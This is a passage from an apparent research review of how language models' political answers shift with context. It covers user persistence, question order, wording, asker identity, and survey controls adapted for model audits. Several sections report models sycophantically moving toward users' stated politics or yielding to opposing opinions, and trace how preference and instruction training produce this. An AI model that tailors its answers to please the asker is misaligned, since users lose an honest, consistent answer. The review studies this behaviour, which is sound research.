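Some of the increase for left-wing users may reflect the models' existing leanings. When users of every political orientation argued for both sides, acceptance of arguments for progressive positions rose from 40 to 68 percent over the five turns, and for conservative positions from 7 to 27 percent. Persistence therefore raised acceptance even for the side the models accepted less often.

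Arguments by real people had less effect than those by simulated users. Elbouanani and colleagues rebuilt 7,075 conversations from the debate website Debate.org and gave the participants' arguments to the models. About 21 percent of the models' final replies accepted the argument, compared with 55 percent when simulated users argued from their own political outlook. The researchers point out that the simulated users had instructions to keep pressing the model toward one position, whereas the real participants had been answering another person and often moved on to a new point. Only 362 of the real conversations had five substantive messages from the user, so experiments with five turns of determined argument may overstate how far models shift in typical political discussions.

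## Whether the human explanations apply to models

Most of the models in these experiments assimilated, meaning that their answers moved toward the user's politics, the outlook of a book they had just been given, or their own earlier answers. Several explanations of human context effects predict this, but so do simpler explanations that apply only to language models. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change something that matters under only one of the explanations.

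| Explanation | What it would mean for a model | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Easier retrieval | An earlier topic makes related considerations more likely to enter the answer | Raise the topic without taking a side or recording an answer |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Earlier material becomes part of the thing judged, or a standard to compare it with | Change only whether the material belongs to the category; the shift should reverse |
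| Conversational norms | The model avoids repeating what the conversation already contains | Introduce a specific and a general question as a pair; the two answers should become less alike |
| Consistency | The model keeps to a position it has taken | Replace its earlier answer with the opposite one; related answers should follow |
| Pleasing the asker | The model fits its answer to the person | Change only the description of the asker |
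| Fatigue | Answers become less careful as the questionnaire goes on | Add unrelated questions; the effect should grow |
| Pattern copying | The model continues a regularity in the earlier answers, whatever they are about | Give the same answer to many unrelated questions; the model should repeat it |

A model's answer also depends on all the earlier text because that text is its input. This is true under every explanation in the table, so it shows why context can matter but not which way an answer will move.

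### Retrieval and fatigue

People recall only some of their beliefs in the few seconds before they answer. A model has no such time limit, but earlier words change the internal activity that produces its next word, which could have a similar effect. The retrieval account predicts that people with mixed views will shift most, and models show a comparable pattern. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had models judge whether actions in short stories were wrong or acceptable, then added a line in which the user disagreed. Across ten models, the share of answers that changed after a fairly confident opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points higher for stories where a model's repeated judgments were split than for those where they were unanimous.

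Almost any explanation would predict that earlier text has its largest effect on evenly split answers, because the same change in a model's raw scores shifts the answer probabilities most when they are evenly split. The result therefore can't show that earlier text works by bringing considerations to mind.

Fatigue is easier to test. A tired respondent should give worse answers after 50 questions than after five. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals, after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The average shift in their answers was about the same after five turns as after 50, which is nearly the length of the Political Compass. In a smaller follow-up, the shift grew with length for Llama 3.2 3B, so long histories may still matter for some models. But models don't tire, and Temkit's main result gives little reason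 to look for an equivalent of fatigue.

### Consistency or copying

If a model ignored its earlier answer, asking again would produce a new draw from the same distribution. Suppose it judges an action "wrong" 80 percent of the time. Even after answering "acceptable", it would switch to "wrong" 80 percent of the time when asked again. Huang and Zhang found that models switched back only about 53 percent as often as expected, which would be 42 percent of the time in this example. When the earlier answer included a written rationale, they switched back 37 to 40 percent as often as expected.

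This resembles a person standing by a stated view, but the content of the rationale seems to matter little. When a user disagreed, models were only slightly more likely to keep an answer if it was accompanied by a rationale. Much of that increase also appeared with filler text of the same length that described careful thought but contained no argument.

Kang's forced branching, which enters each possible first answer in turn, can separate the effect of an answer from the effect of having asked the question. With K_AB(yes | no) as the probability of "yes" to question B after a "no" to question A,

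effect of the answer = K_AB(yes | yes) − K_AB(yes | no)

effect of being asked = ½ [K_AB(yes | yes) + K_AB(yes | no)] − p_B(yes)

If a model says "yes" to question B with probability 0.9 after answering "yes" to question A, 0.3 after answering "no" to A, and 0.5 when B comes first, then the effect of its answer to A is 0.6 (0.9 minus 0.3). The effect of being asked A is 0.1 (the average of 0.9 and 0.3, minus 0.5). If the model keeps its answers consistent or copies its earlier answer, the effect of the answer should be large. Retrieval can produce an effect of being asked even when the answer makes no difference.

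Copying predicts an effect even when the earlier questions are unrelated to the later one, but consistency does not. In Sandhan and colleagues' falsified personality test, two models repeated the middle option on every statement, including statements about different traits, which suggests that those models were copying.

Temkit's experiment shows that earlier turns can change a model's judgments even when no user has expressed an opinion for it to agree with, but it is weak evidence that models copy their earlier answers. Temkit concludes that models drift toward those answers, but the direction of the effect is unclear. By the study's formula, the negative score after mostly "no" histories means that "no" became less common. In the follow-up with two models, the probability of "yes" rose after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. The histories also mixed two influences, because the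 items that received a "no" were bad ones. Copying would make the next "no" more likely, while comparison with bad items would make the next item look better.

### Pleasing the asker

A white voter in Virginia might have felt awkward telling a black interviewer that he opposed Wilder. A model could behave similarly without any such feeling if its training rewarded agreement. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of preference data published by Anthropic. The analysis found that whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

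If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should show little of it beforehand. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this with three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The stage before preference training is instruction training, in which the model learns from example requests and replies. One of the paper's three tests describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology. The table shows how often the model chose the user's side, in percent.

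| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it plays a secondary role, and note that the models had already reached at least 85 percent of their final sycophancy scores after instruction training. That percentage is too high for the opinion test, because a model that ignored the user would still choose the user's side about half the time if users' views were balanced. Measured from that 50 percent baseline, OLMo 3 had reached only 68 percent of its final sycophancy after instruction training. Most of the rest came after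 preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 741 training checkpoints of 30 open models. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. Most models already yielded to users before instruction or preference training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 0.59 only 2,000 steps later, after the developers had added instruction-style text. Between the end of pretraining and the released model, this effect typically changed by 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

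Later training more clearly influenced which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting this pattern from the version just after preference training removed 85 percent of the remaining error, compared with 19 percent when predicting it from a different model built on the same base. If political questions work the same way, preference training could change which issues a model is sycophantic on without changing its average sycophancy.

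*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* attributes some of the conflicting findings to measurement. A model may change its answer often because a user's claim affects it strongly or because it had little confidence in the answer to begin with. Later training mostly changes the model's confidence in its answer.

"Wanting to please" also seems to be more than one tendency. Huang and Zhang ranked models by how far their answers moved when a user stated the opposite opinion, and again when a user only questioned the answer. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, although a single tendency to please the user should have made them similar. GPT-5 mini changed 38 percentage points more of its answers after a stated opinion, but only 5 points more after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding figures were 13 and 22 points.

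### Human-like patterns and human-like causes

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions adapted from Pew surveys. Some pairs differed in ways that influence people's answers, such as the order of the options or the addition of "don't know". Others differed only by typing errors or scrambled letters, which people generally ignore. No model reproduced all five of the human biases tested, and every model reacted significantly to typing errors or scrambled letters. Even Llama 2 70B, the most human-like model, did so on the questions used to test three of the five biases.

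Preference training did not make the models respond more like people in these tests. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to changes that influence people, and more to spelling errors. These models are now several generations old, and question order was not one of the five biases tested.

Work on newer models has found a similar mixture. Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models moved toward the center when offered a middle option, as people do. But typing errors and paraphrases still changed answers. After such changes, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced their original distribution of answers exactly in more than half of cases, while Llama 3.2 1B did so in fewer than 5 percent. On acquiescence, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports from its own tests that some models favor "yes" and others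 "no". It also cites a 2025 study by Braun in which models leaned toward "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency.

Models can also show order effects where studies detect none in people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), presentation order had a large effect on how Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged people in different professions, but no significant effect on human participants. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked about affordable housing near to and far from the respondent. Question order changed the estimated effect of distance by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models. The change in people was 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero. However, its 95 percent interval (about −0.17 to 0.24) includes changes as large as those in two of the models, so this study is weaker evidence that models and people differ.

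A close match between models and people would not show that their order effects have the same cause either. Kang's repetition rule, under which a model sometimes repeats its first answer and otherwise ignores it, satisfies the QQ equality exactly, though it does not involve fairness, comparison or beliefs about either question. Suppose a model says "yes" to A 70 percent of the time and to B 40 percent of the time when each comes first, and repeats its first answer half the time. Each question then gets a "yes" 55 percent of the time in second position, so the "yes" rates move closer together, as in the Clinton–Gore poll. The two answers differ 27 percent of the time in both orders, as the equality requires.

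The equality can fail if the model repeats more often in one order than in the other. With r_AB and r_BA as the two repetition rates and S as the chance that independent answers would differ, Kang shows that

q = (r_BA − r_AB) · S.

In the example, S is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so rates of 0.3 and 0.5 would give a q of 0.108. A researcher could look for this relationship across many question pairs, but the answers would have to vary much more than they did in Kang's pilot. Wang and colleagues rejected simple repetition in people because the order effects were unrelated to the gap between the first-position answers. The same result in a model would count against simple repetition there too.

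### Apparent cases of contrast

Grok's replies seem to show contrast in Timoneda's abortion conversations. When strongly liberal users, who wanted no restrictions, summarized their views, Grok argued for restrictions. Its replies to them averaged 3.49 on a scale where higher scores favor legality, compared with 4.98 for undecided users.

But these users had said different things, so this is not a change in the answer to a fixed question. When they all then asked whether abortion should be legal, Grok's answers that took a position averaged about 4.1 for strongly liberal users and 0.1 for strongly conservative ones. If Grok had excluded the liberal users' view and used it as a standard of comparison, its answers to them should have been more restrictive than its answers to others.

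A fixed position explains the earlier replies better. A model that favored some restrictions would object to a user who wanted none and might not argue with an undecided one. But such a model should also have given every user the same final answer, and Grok did not, so neither account fits the whole conversation.

Disagreement can look like assimilation on this scale because the graders scored the position a reply reached, not whether it opposed the user. Claude's replies to strongly conservative users' summaries averaged 2.97, on the users' side of the midpoint. But these users wanted no exceptions, and every reply argued for some, such as for rape or ectopic pregnancy.

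GPT-5.5 showed a smaller apparent contrast on gun control. Users who were more liberal on abortion received answers slightly less favorable to gun control, with a statistically significant slope of −0.04. The slope was −0.09 when GPT-5.5 graded the answers and 0.01 when Claude did, so the apparent contrast probably reflects how the graders scored one-word replies.

Kimi-K2.5 is a better case. In Fu and colleagues' experiment with news comments, it moved away from opinions that users stated, although it moved toward the politics of their group. A fixed position would have produced no difference between users who argued for opposite sides. Exclusion could explain the result, but so could a conversational norm of adding something new, since the user has already made one side's case and a new comment would make the other's. Asking for a numerical rating instead of a comment would help distinguish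 these explanations. A rating can't repeat the user's arguments, so the contrast should shrink if the norm causes it and remain if exclusion does.

### A proposed test of inclusion and exclusion

The following proposed experiment adapts the German scandal study to an invented legislature, so that a model can't rely on what it has learned about real politicians.

The model reads a short news report about a senator, then rates on a 0 to 100 scale how trustworthy it finds either the senate as a whole or another named senator. In one version of the report the senator took bribes, and in a control version of the same length the senator opened a library. The researcher asks each question in a new conversation. The user states no view and the conversation contains no earlier rating, so neither sycophancy nor copying an earlier answer can explain a difference in ratings between the two versions.

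Inclusion predicts that the bribery report should lower the rating of the senate compared with the control report, and exclusion predicts that it should raise the rating of the other senator. If negative words simply make negative answers more likely, both ratings should fall. A model with a fixed opinion of politicians should give the same ratings after either report.

A further version would change only the category boundary, using one sentence that says either that the corrupt senator still serves or that the senator left before the current members took office. If the model merely treats a former member as irrelevant, the bribery report should not change its rating of the current senate. The exclusion account predicts instead that the rating will rise above the control.

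The researcher should repeat the experiment with many invented names and several types of misconduct, and vary how many honest senators the report mentions. Under the inclusion account, the fall in the senate's rating should shrink as the number of honest senators grows. Descriptions of the original German study may be in the models' training data, so the report should not resemble it closely. To test political lean in the same way, the researcher could replace the bribes with an extreme tax plan from one member of an invented party, then ask the model how left-wing the party is or how left-wing another member's milder plan is.

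## How much of a single-prompt score is stable

A model's answers can change with the wording of the question, the order of the options, who is asking, and the earlier conversation. To find out how much of a reported lean is stable, researchers have to measure these effects on the same scale as the lean.

### The parts of a score

The score of a single answer can be treated as a sum:

answer = μ + item + wording + order + asker + history + interactions + noise

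Here μ is the average answer over all the questions and contexts the auditor cares about. The next five terms measure how much the question, its wording, the order of the options, the asker and the earlier conversation each raise or lower the answer. Interactions are effects that depend on one another, as when reversing the options matters only under one wording. Noise is the difference that remains between two identical runs.

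Suppose an auditor picks one context at random and gives a questionnaire of k statements n times. If the statements are a random sample of political questions, the variance of the average score around μ is roughly

V_item / k + V_wording + V_order + V_asker + V_history + V_interactions + V_noise / n

where V_noise is the variance of the whole questionnaire's score between identical runs. Repeating the test divides only the last term by n. Adding statements shrinks the item term and some of the interactions. The other terms keep their full size, because every answer comes from the same wording, option order, asker and history.

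Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model answering the Political Compass at random would get economic scores with a variance of 3.91, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Averaging 100 runs cuts that to 0.2 points and gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.4. They also found that real models' scores often vary across test languages, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.8 points, which an audit in one language can't average out. Language would account for 6 to 14 percent of the combined variance from language and noise in a single run, but 86 to 94 percent after averaging 100 runs. An audit that averaged 100 runs in English would therefore give a narrow interval around a score that may hold only for English.

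Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise but can make the wording matter more. For example, a model at temperature 1 might agree with a statement 55 percent of the time under one wording and 45 percent under another, a difference of 10 percentage points. At temperature zero, it would always agree under the first wording and always disagree under the second. Debevc and colleagues found this trade-off in the larger models they tested, especially the Qwen ones. The total variation stayed about the same at every temperature, but more of it came from the prompt at low temperatures. A small rewording may therefore change a model's answers even if they are identical in every run at temperature zero.

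### How large the parts are

Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the test at once, including the language, the instructions, the answer labels and the order of the options. For each model and condition, they drew 300 combinations of settings so that every setting of every feature appeared about equally often. This design measures each feature's average effect well, but it can't identify every interaction between features.

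Language, instruction wording, option arrangement and an opening disclaimer had statistically significant effects on both axes in all seven models above one billion parameters. So did the wording of the persona when the prompt assigned one. With 5,400 configurations per model, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so an effect's size matters more than its significance. Language had one of the largest effects, and storing the model's weights at lower precision generally had the smallest.

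These shifts are large enough to change a model's exact score but often too small to move it to the other side of the axis. Gemma 3 12B's average economic score without a persona was −2.73, more than three times the size of the largest typical language effect. If a model averages −0.5, changing the language could easily change the sign of its score.

Kamal and colleagues tested four smaller open models with ten wordings of the instructions and several decoding settings, such as temperature. The decoding settings hardly affected the scores. Wording significantly affected every model's economic score, but not every model's social score.

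They then trained the models further on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, and repeated the test about 2,700 times in total. With these versions included, wording had a significant effect on both axes for all four models. A rough conversion of the study's F-statistics suggests that wording accounted for 5 to 29 percent of the variation that the additional training left unexplained, depending on the model and the axis. The additional training usually changed the scores too, even when the text was not political. A score therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and an update meant to improve the model's summaries could change the score.

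Kamal and colleagues also report that wording and additional training interact, though their results show this clearly only for Gemma and Mistral. An auditor of those models can't assume that a wording effect measured in one version will be the same in the next.

A change of wording can even decide which side a model seems to be on. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. They used ten ways of asking for a response and three versions of each statement, one of which reversed its politics. With three runs of each, this produced 88,110 responses, nearly all in free text. Their score is

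bias = ½ [(agree − disagree on right-wing statements) − (agree − disagree on left-wing statements)],

where "agree" and "disagree" are shares of the valid answers. It runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and a model that agrees with everything scores zero.

For base models, which have had no instruction training, scores depended heavily on how the request was worded. Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt was "Please respond to the provided statement." Part of this instability comes from poor answers, many of which were unrelated to the statement or too unclear to classify. The instruction-tuned models stayed on the left or near the center under all ten requests, though the size of their lean varied. Their steadier result is the relevant one for the chatbots people use, which are also instruction-tuned, although all 11 models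 date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models can be less stable than older ones. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Cohen's kappa to measure how often a model gives the same answers after the instructions change, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. Averaged over three rewordings, kappa was 0.96 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for GPT-5.4, 0.76 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 0.61 for the small GPT-5.4 Nano.

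Individual answers can also be much less stable than the total score. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), swapping the positions of the options changed 17 to 31 percent of choices in three open models. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the total, as they can with question order.

### Why estimates of the shares disagree

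Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much context matters. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires. According to Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variance in their results and the phrasing of the prompt under 2 percent. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), by contrast, the system prompt explained 88 to 96 percent of the variance, depending on the political axis, and the choice of model less than 3 percent.

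Both can be right, because a share of variance depends on what the researchers varied. Sakhawat and colleagues reworded the prompt, whereas the other study used system prompts that described the model's politics, some of them in extreme terms. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across models, 0.3 points across rewordings, and 5 points across political personas. Differences between models would then account for 1 / (1 + 0.09), or 92 percent, of the variance in an experiment that varies only the wording, but 1 / (1 + 25), or 4 percent, in one that tests the same models and varies only the persona.

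These percentages therefore can't be interpreted without the list of contexts used to calculate them. Few users tell a chatbot to act as a Marxist, so the 88 to 96 percent shows how far an operator could push a model but is a poor guide to everyday use. The under-2-percent figure excludes the effects of who is asking and what was said earlier in the conversation, which often matter more than phrasing.

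### The case for stability

The default left lean is one of the most consistently replicated findings about language models. Törnberg and Schimmel found it on all three of their instruments. On the 293 Pew questions that most divided the parties, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 75 to 82 percent of the time. When they ran combinations of model, question and asker four times each, the model chose the same answer every time in more than half of them.

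Other researchers have found the left lean with other questionnaires and in other countries. Barmettler gave 66 models from 27 families a questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered tightly to the left of the parliament's average, with a narrower spread along the left-right axis than four of the six main parties. Chinese and Western models did not differ significantly, nor did open and closed ones.

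Switching languages doesn't always change the score much either. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found few differences between five languages and many between models. But its main comparison covers only the six models that passed more than half of the study's robustness tests, which leaves out the models most likely to vary.

Debevc and colleagues warn against relying on a single run, but their results are further evidence of stability. When they averaged over 14 languages and hundreds of prompt variations, the larger models still came out on the libertarian left. If a particular format had caused the lean, this averaging should have removed it. However, the lean is a tendency across many answers rather than a consistent ideology. Even Gemma 3 27B, which had the most consistent economic answers, gave the left-wing answer to only 71 percent of the economic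 statements.

Random noise, an unlucky wording or an unusual questionnaire therefore can't explain the default lean of today's large models. But nearly all of this evidence comes from fresh conversations, so it doesn't show what happens after the user has said something political.

### From questionnaires to referendums

The instruments are also similar, since most ask about general principles or short policy proposals. Barmettler therefore gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. One model refused almost every time, which left eight.

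On the Smartvote questionnaire, these models generally agreed more with parties further to the left. The average rank correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it was −0.77. On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with the center and center-right parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire. Some of that drop comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote, but Barmettler argues that the change in format can't explain why the ranking of the parties changed.

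Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they see a specific bill. Left-wing parties more often campaign for change, so a model that rejects more bills will agree with them less, even if its views haven't moved right. Grok and Mistral fit this description. Grok voted no on 91 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and on 94 percent of those where yes was the conservative vote. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general tendency to vote no can't explain their results.

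Memory is another possible cause. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, most likely because it knew some of the results or could predict them. Barmettler argues that remembering the outcomes wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with, but a model that always votes with the majority will agree most with the parties that win most often, which in Switzerland tend to be in the center. Models were not significantly less likely to match the outcomes of referendums held after their release, but for some models there were very few such referendums.

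Barmettler also found that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes (a correlation of −0.25). With eight models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.55, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The models' questionnaire positions were also so close together that they gave little basis for predicting votes. The whole group's shift toward the center is the stronger result. It shows that "left of center" may describe how models respond to a type of question, and that adding more questions of that type would not reveal this.

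### One model, two mixes of users

A model's average lean across users depends on who those users are. In the hypothetical example below, an auditor scores one model's answers to three types of user from −10 (left) to 10 (right), then calculates its average lean in two products.

| What users say about their politics | Model's score | Share of users, general chatbot | Share of users, conservative magazine's app |
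|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | −5 | 20% | 10% |
| Nothing | −4 | 70% | 20% |
| Conservative | +3 | 10% | 70% |
| **Average lean** | | **−3.5** | **+0.8** |

Both products use the same model, so a single-prompt audit would give −4 for each. That is a good estimate for the general chatbot but has the wrong sign for the magazine's app. The average would reach zero only if 57 percent of users called themselves conservative and the rest said nothing about their politics. The default direction can therefore be a reasonable guide to a product in which few people mention their politics, even if the model adapts strongly to those who do.

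An auditor who doesn't know the mix of users could report a range instead. *POW* (2025) applies the idea of the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable, to language models. It uses tasks that bring out political positions indirectly to map which views each of 28 models will express, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse. Many of the models had a left-wing default, but they differed considerably in which other positions they would express. Two models with the same default score can therefore behave quite differently when a user asks for a different position.

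A range also depends on how strongly the auditor's prompts push the model toward a position. In Debevc and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −7.42 when it played a Marxist and +6.94 when it played a supporter of laissez-faire. Those limits show how well the model can play a role, whereas the range in the hypothetical example, from −5 to +3, measures how the model treats people who have merely said who they are.

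### Whether rankings survive

A single-prompt score can support a claim about direction under default conditions, such as "this model answers left of center on this questionnaire when it knows nothing about the user." It can also support a comparison between two models that took the same test in the same way. The difference between models i and j in context c is

(μᵢ − μⱼ) + (γᵢ꜀ − γⱼ꜀),

where γ is the interaction, meaning how much more or less than average that model responds to the context. Anything that moves both models equally cancels out. The comparison holds in another context only if the interactions there are too small to reverse it.

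Model rankings often seem to be stable under ordinary rewording. Phrasing explained under 2 percent of the variance in Sakhawat and colleagues' study, and an effect that small can rarely reorder models whose scores are far apart. Changing the questionnaire has a larger effect. Faulborn and colleagues ranked their 11 models on the Political Compass and again on the World Values Survey, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones. If there were no ties, 11 of the 55 pairs of models changed order on cultural issues and 8 did on economic ones.

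Changing who asks the questions can completely overturn the models' ranking. The table shows how closely the order of Törnberg and Schimmel's six models with each asker matches the default order, based on their results for the 30 most partisan questions. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Asker | Rank correlation with the default order |
|---|---|
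| Progressive Democrat | 0.83 |
| Student | 0.75 |
| Ordinary American | −0.14 |
| Conservative Republican | −0.54 |
| Retiree | −0.60 |

With only six models, these correlations are very uncertain. The figure for the retiree means little, because all six models were nearly tied in that condition. The result for the conservative Republican is more informative. Of the six models, GPT-5 gave answers closest to Democrats' by default and furthest from them when the asker was a conservative Republican, a change far too large to be noise.

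*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* reports a similar result for system prompts. The interaction between model and prompt accounted for three to seven times as much variance as the model alone. If the interaction is r times as large, the correlation between models' scores under two randomly chosen prompts is about 1 / (1 + r), or 0.13 to 0.25 here. Knowing which model is furthest left under one of those prompts would therefore help little in guessing which is furthest left under another.

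## Which survey controls transfer to model audits

If changing who asks the question can reverse the ranking of two models, an auditor has to decide which parts of the context to vary and which to keep constant. Survey researchers have methods for both. Some work on models with almost no changes, while others depend on people forgetting, getting tired or differing from one another. In the table, "tested" means that someone has published results from using the method on language models.

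| Survey control | Use in a model audit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random question order | Same, in sequential and battery modes | Tested, mostly on non-political questions |
| Counterbalanced options and labels | Same | Tested on political questions |
| Statements balanced in direction | Same, or rebalance the scoring | Tested on political questions |
| Varied interviewers | Vary the stated asker | Tested on political questions |
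| Constant order over time | Same, with a fixed model version and settings | Tested for one pair of releases |
| Published wording and order | Publish the whole prompt and all settings | Existing practice in some studies |
| Buffer items | Start a new conversation | Tested; buffers inside a conversation are a proposal |
| General question before specific ones | Ask each question first in its own conversation | Proposal |
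| Test–retest | Repeat runs under every condition, and reword | Tested |
| Random sample of respondents | Sample statements and contexts | Tested for statements; a proposal for contexts |
| Limits on questionnaire length | Measure the effect of context length | Proposal, with some partial evidence |

### Controls that work almost unchanged

Pollsters who randomize question order give each respondent a different sequence, so that no single sequence determines the result. An auditor can likewise draw a new order for every sequential or battery run, and Kreutner and colleagues' software does this automatically. Single-item mode has no question order to randomize. To measure the order effect as well, the auditor needs repeated runs in one fixed order, like those in Kim and Cho's media survey.

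When auditors compare a sequential run with a human survey that used a fixed question order, they should use the survey's order rather than a random one. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that averaging over arbitrary orders makes the simulation estimate a different quantity from the one the survey measured.

Counterbalancing the answer options matters in every presentation mode. Kreutner and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last in the list as when it came first. Williams and colleagues measured this kind of effect, then kept the reversed options for half of their samples to reduce the bias in their main results. A list of parties has many sensible orders, but an agreement scale has only two, because scrambling it would confuse the question.

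Survey designers counter acquiescence by balancing statements that a left-wing respondent would accept with ones that a right-wing respondent would accept. Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reworded version and a political opposite of each of their 89 statements. One of the researchers checked all 178 and found two errors. But an opposite is not always an exact negation. One original statement favors a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, while its opposite says it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament. Someone could reject the original without finding the opposite crucial. Deciding which side a statement belongs to also takes judgment. Two coders had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on this, where 1 is perfect.

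An auditor who wants to keep the original questionnaire can rebalance the scoring instead. Debevc and colleagues did this when they counted how often a model's preferred answers pointed in a given political direction. On the Political Compass's social axis, agreement points one way for 31 statements and the other way for 12, so a model that always agreed would score 31/43, or 72 percent, in the first direction. They calculated the share separately for each group and averaged the two results, which gives such a model 50 percent. This reduces precision because each of the 12 statements now counts about 2.6 times as much as each of the 31. If all statements vary equally, the standard error rises by about 11 percent.

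Polling companies can assign interviewers of different backgrounds at random and compare the answers. An auditor can do the same by changing the sentence in the prompt that describes the asker, and Törnberg and Schimmel recommend reporting both the default score and how it changes with the asker. The control fails if the model treats that sentence as an instruction to answer from the asker's point of view. "I'm a retired teacher and I usually vote Republican" is less likely to be read this way than "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", though nobody has compared the two wordings. Varying the asker also doesn't show how the model responds to kinds of askers the auditor didn't include.

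Comparisons over time need a constant question order. In an example on Pew Research Center's *question order* page, 82 percent of respondents said that Democratic leaders should work with Republican leaders, but the figure was 71 percent among people first asked whether Republican leaders should work with President Obama. A pollster who changed the order between two surveys could have reported an 11-point fall in support for cooperation when nobody had changed their mind. Pew therefore advises repeating a question with the same wording and in a similar context.

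For a model, keeping the context similar also means keeping the system prompt and settings the same. Timoneda fixed the model versions before collecting data, including a dated snapshot of GPT-5.5, and used the same script for both Grok releases. Even when the question order stays the same, its effect may change with a new release.

Pew also publishes the exact wording and sequence of its questions with every survey report. Kim and Cho's media survey shows how much wording can matter. The original item asked about a "short-form OTT service", and Koreans associate "OTT" with subscription streaming. When the researchers removed the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's simulated people who used short-form video rose from 31.6 to 76.8 percent. Readers would need the exact wording, not just the label "short-form video use", to interpret either number.

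A model audit needs a fuller record than a poll does, because formatting, settings and the model version can all change the answers. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) had 16 models interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases. They published the dated version of each model and a digital fingerprint of the prompt template and cases, so anyone can check whether a rerun uses the same text. Even a complete record can't guarantee that the audit can be repeated, since a provider may withdraw the model.

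### Controls that need changing

A buffer item is an unrelated question placed between two related ones to weaken the first one's influence on the second. Buffers are unreliable even with people. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's abortion experiment, the earlier questions had more influence when other questions came in between. A model still has the earlier question word for word in its context, however many buffers follow. An auditor who wants no carryover can start a new conversation, which removes it completely.

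Within a conversation, a buffer may also influence the answer being measured. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of answered questions before the one they wanted to measure, and found that the last of these strongly influenced the result. A buffer would occupy that last position, so an auditor who needs buffers should try several and report how much the choice affects the results.

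Pollsters often ask a general question before the specific ones it covers, so that a question about hospitals, for example, doesn't affect a rating of the government as a whole. In a sequential audit, this order protects only the general answer, and the model may then make its specific answers consistent with that one. In battery mode, the order protects neither kind of answer, because the model receives all the questions before it answers any. The auditor can instead ask each question in its own conversation, then ask them together in both orders to measure how the general and specific questions affect each other's answers.

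In a test–retest check, researchers interview the same people again after some weeks, hoping that they have forgotten their earlier answers but not changed their views. A model in a new conversation has no earlier answer to remember, so the auditor can repeat the question at once. But agreement between identical runs depends heavily on the temperature, and a badly worded question can get the same answer every time at temperature zero. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) therefore limits its stability result to GPT-5-mini at temperature 1. It did not repeat its questions with Gemini, which it ran at temperature zero.

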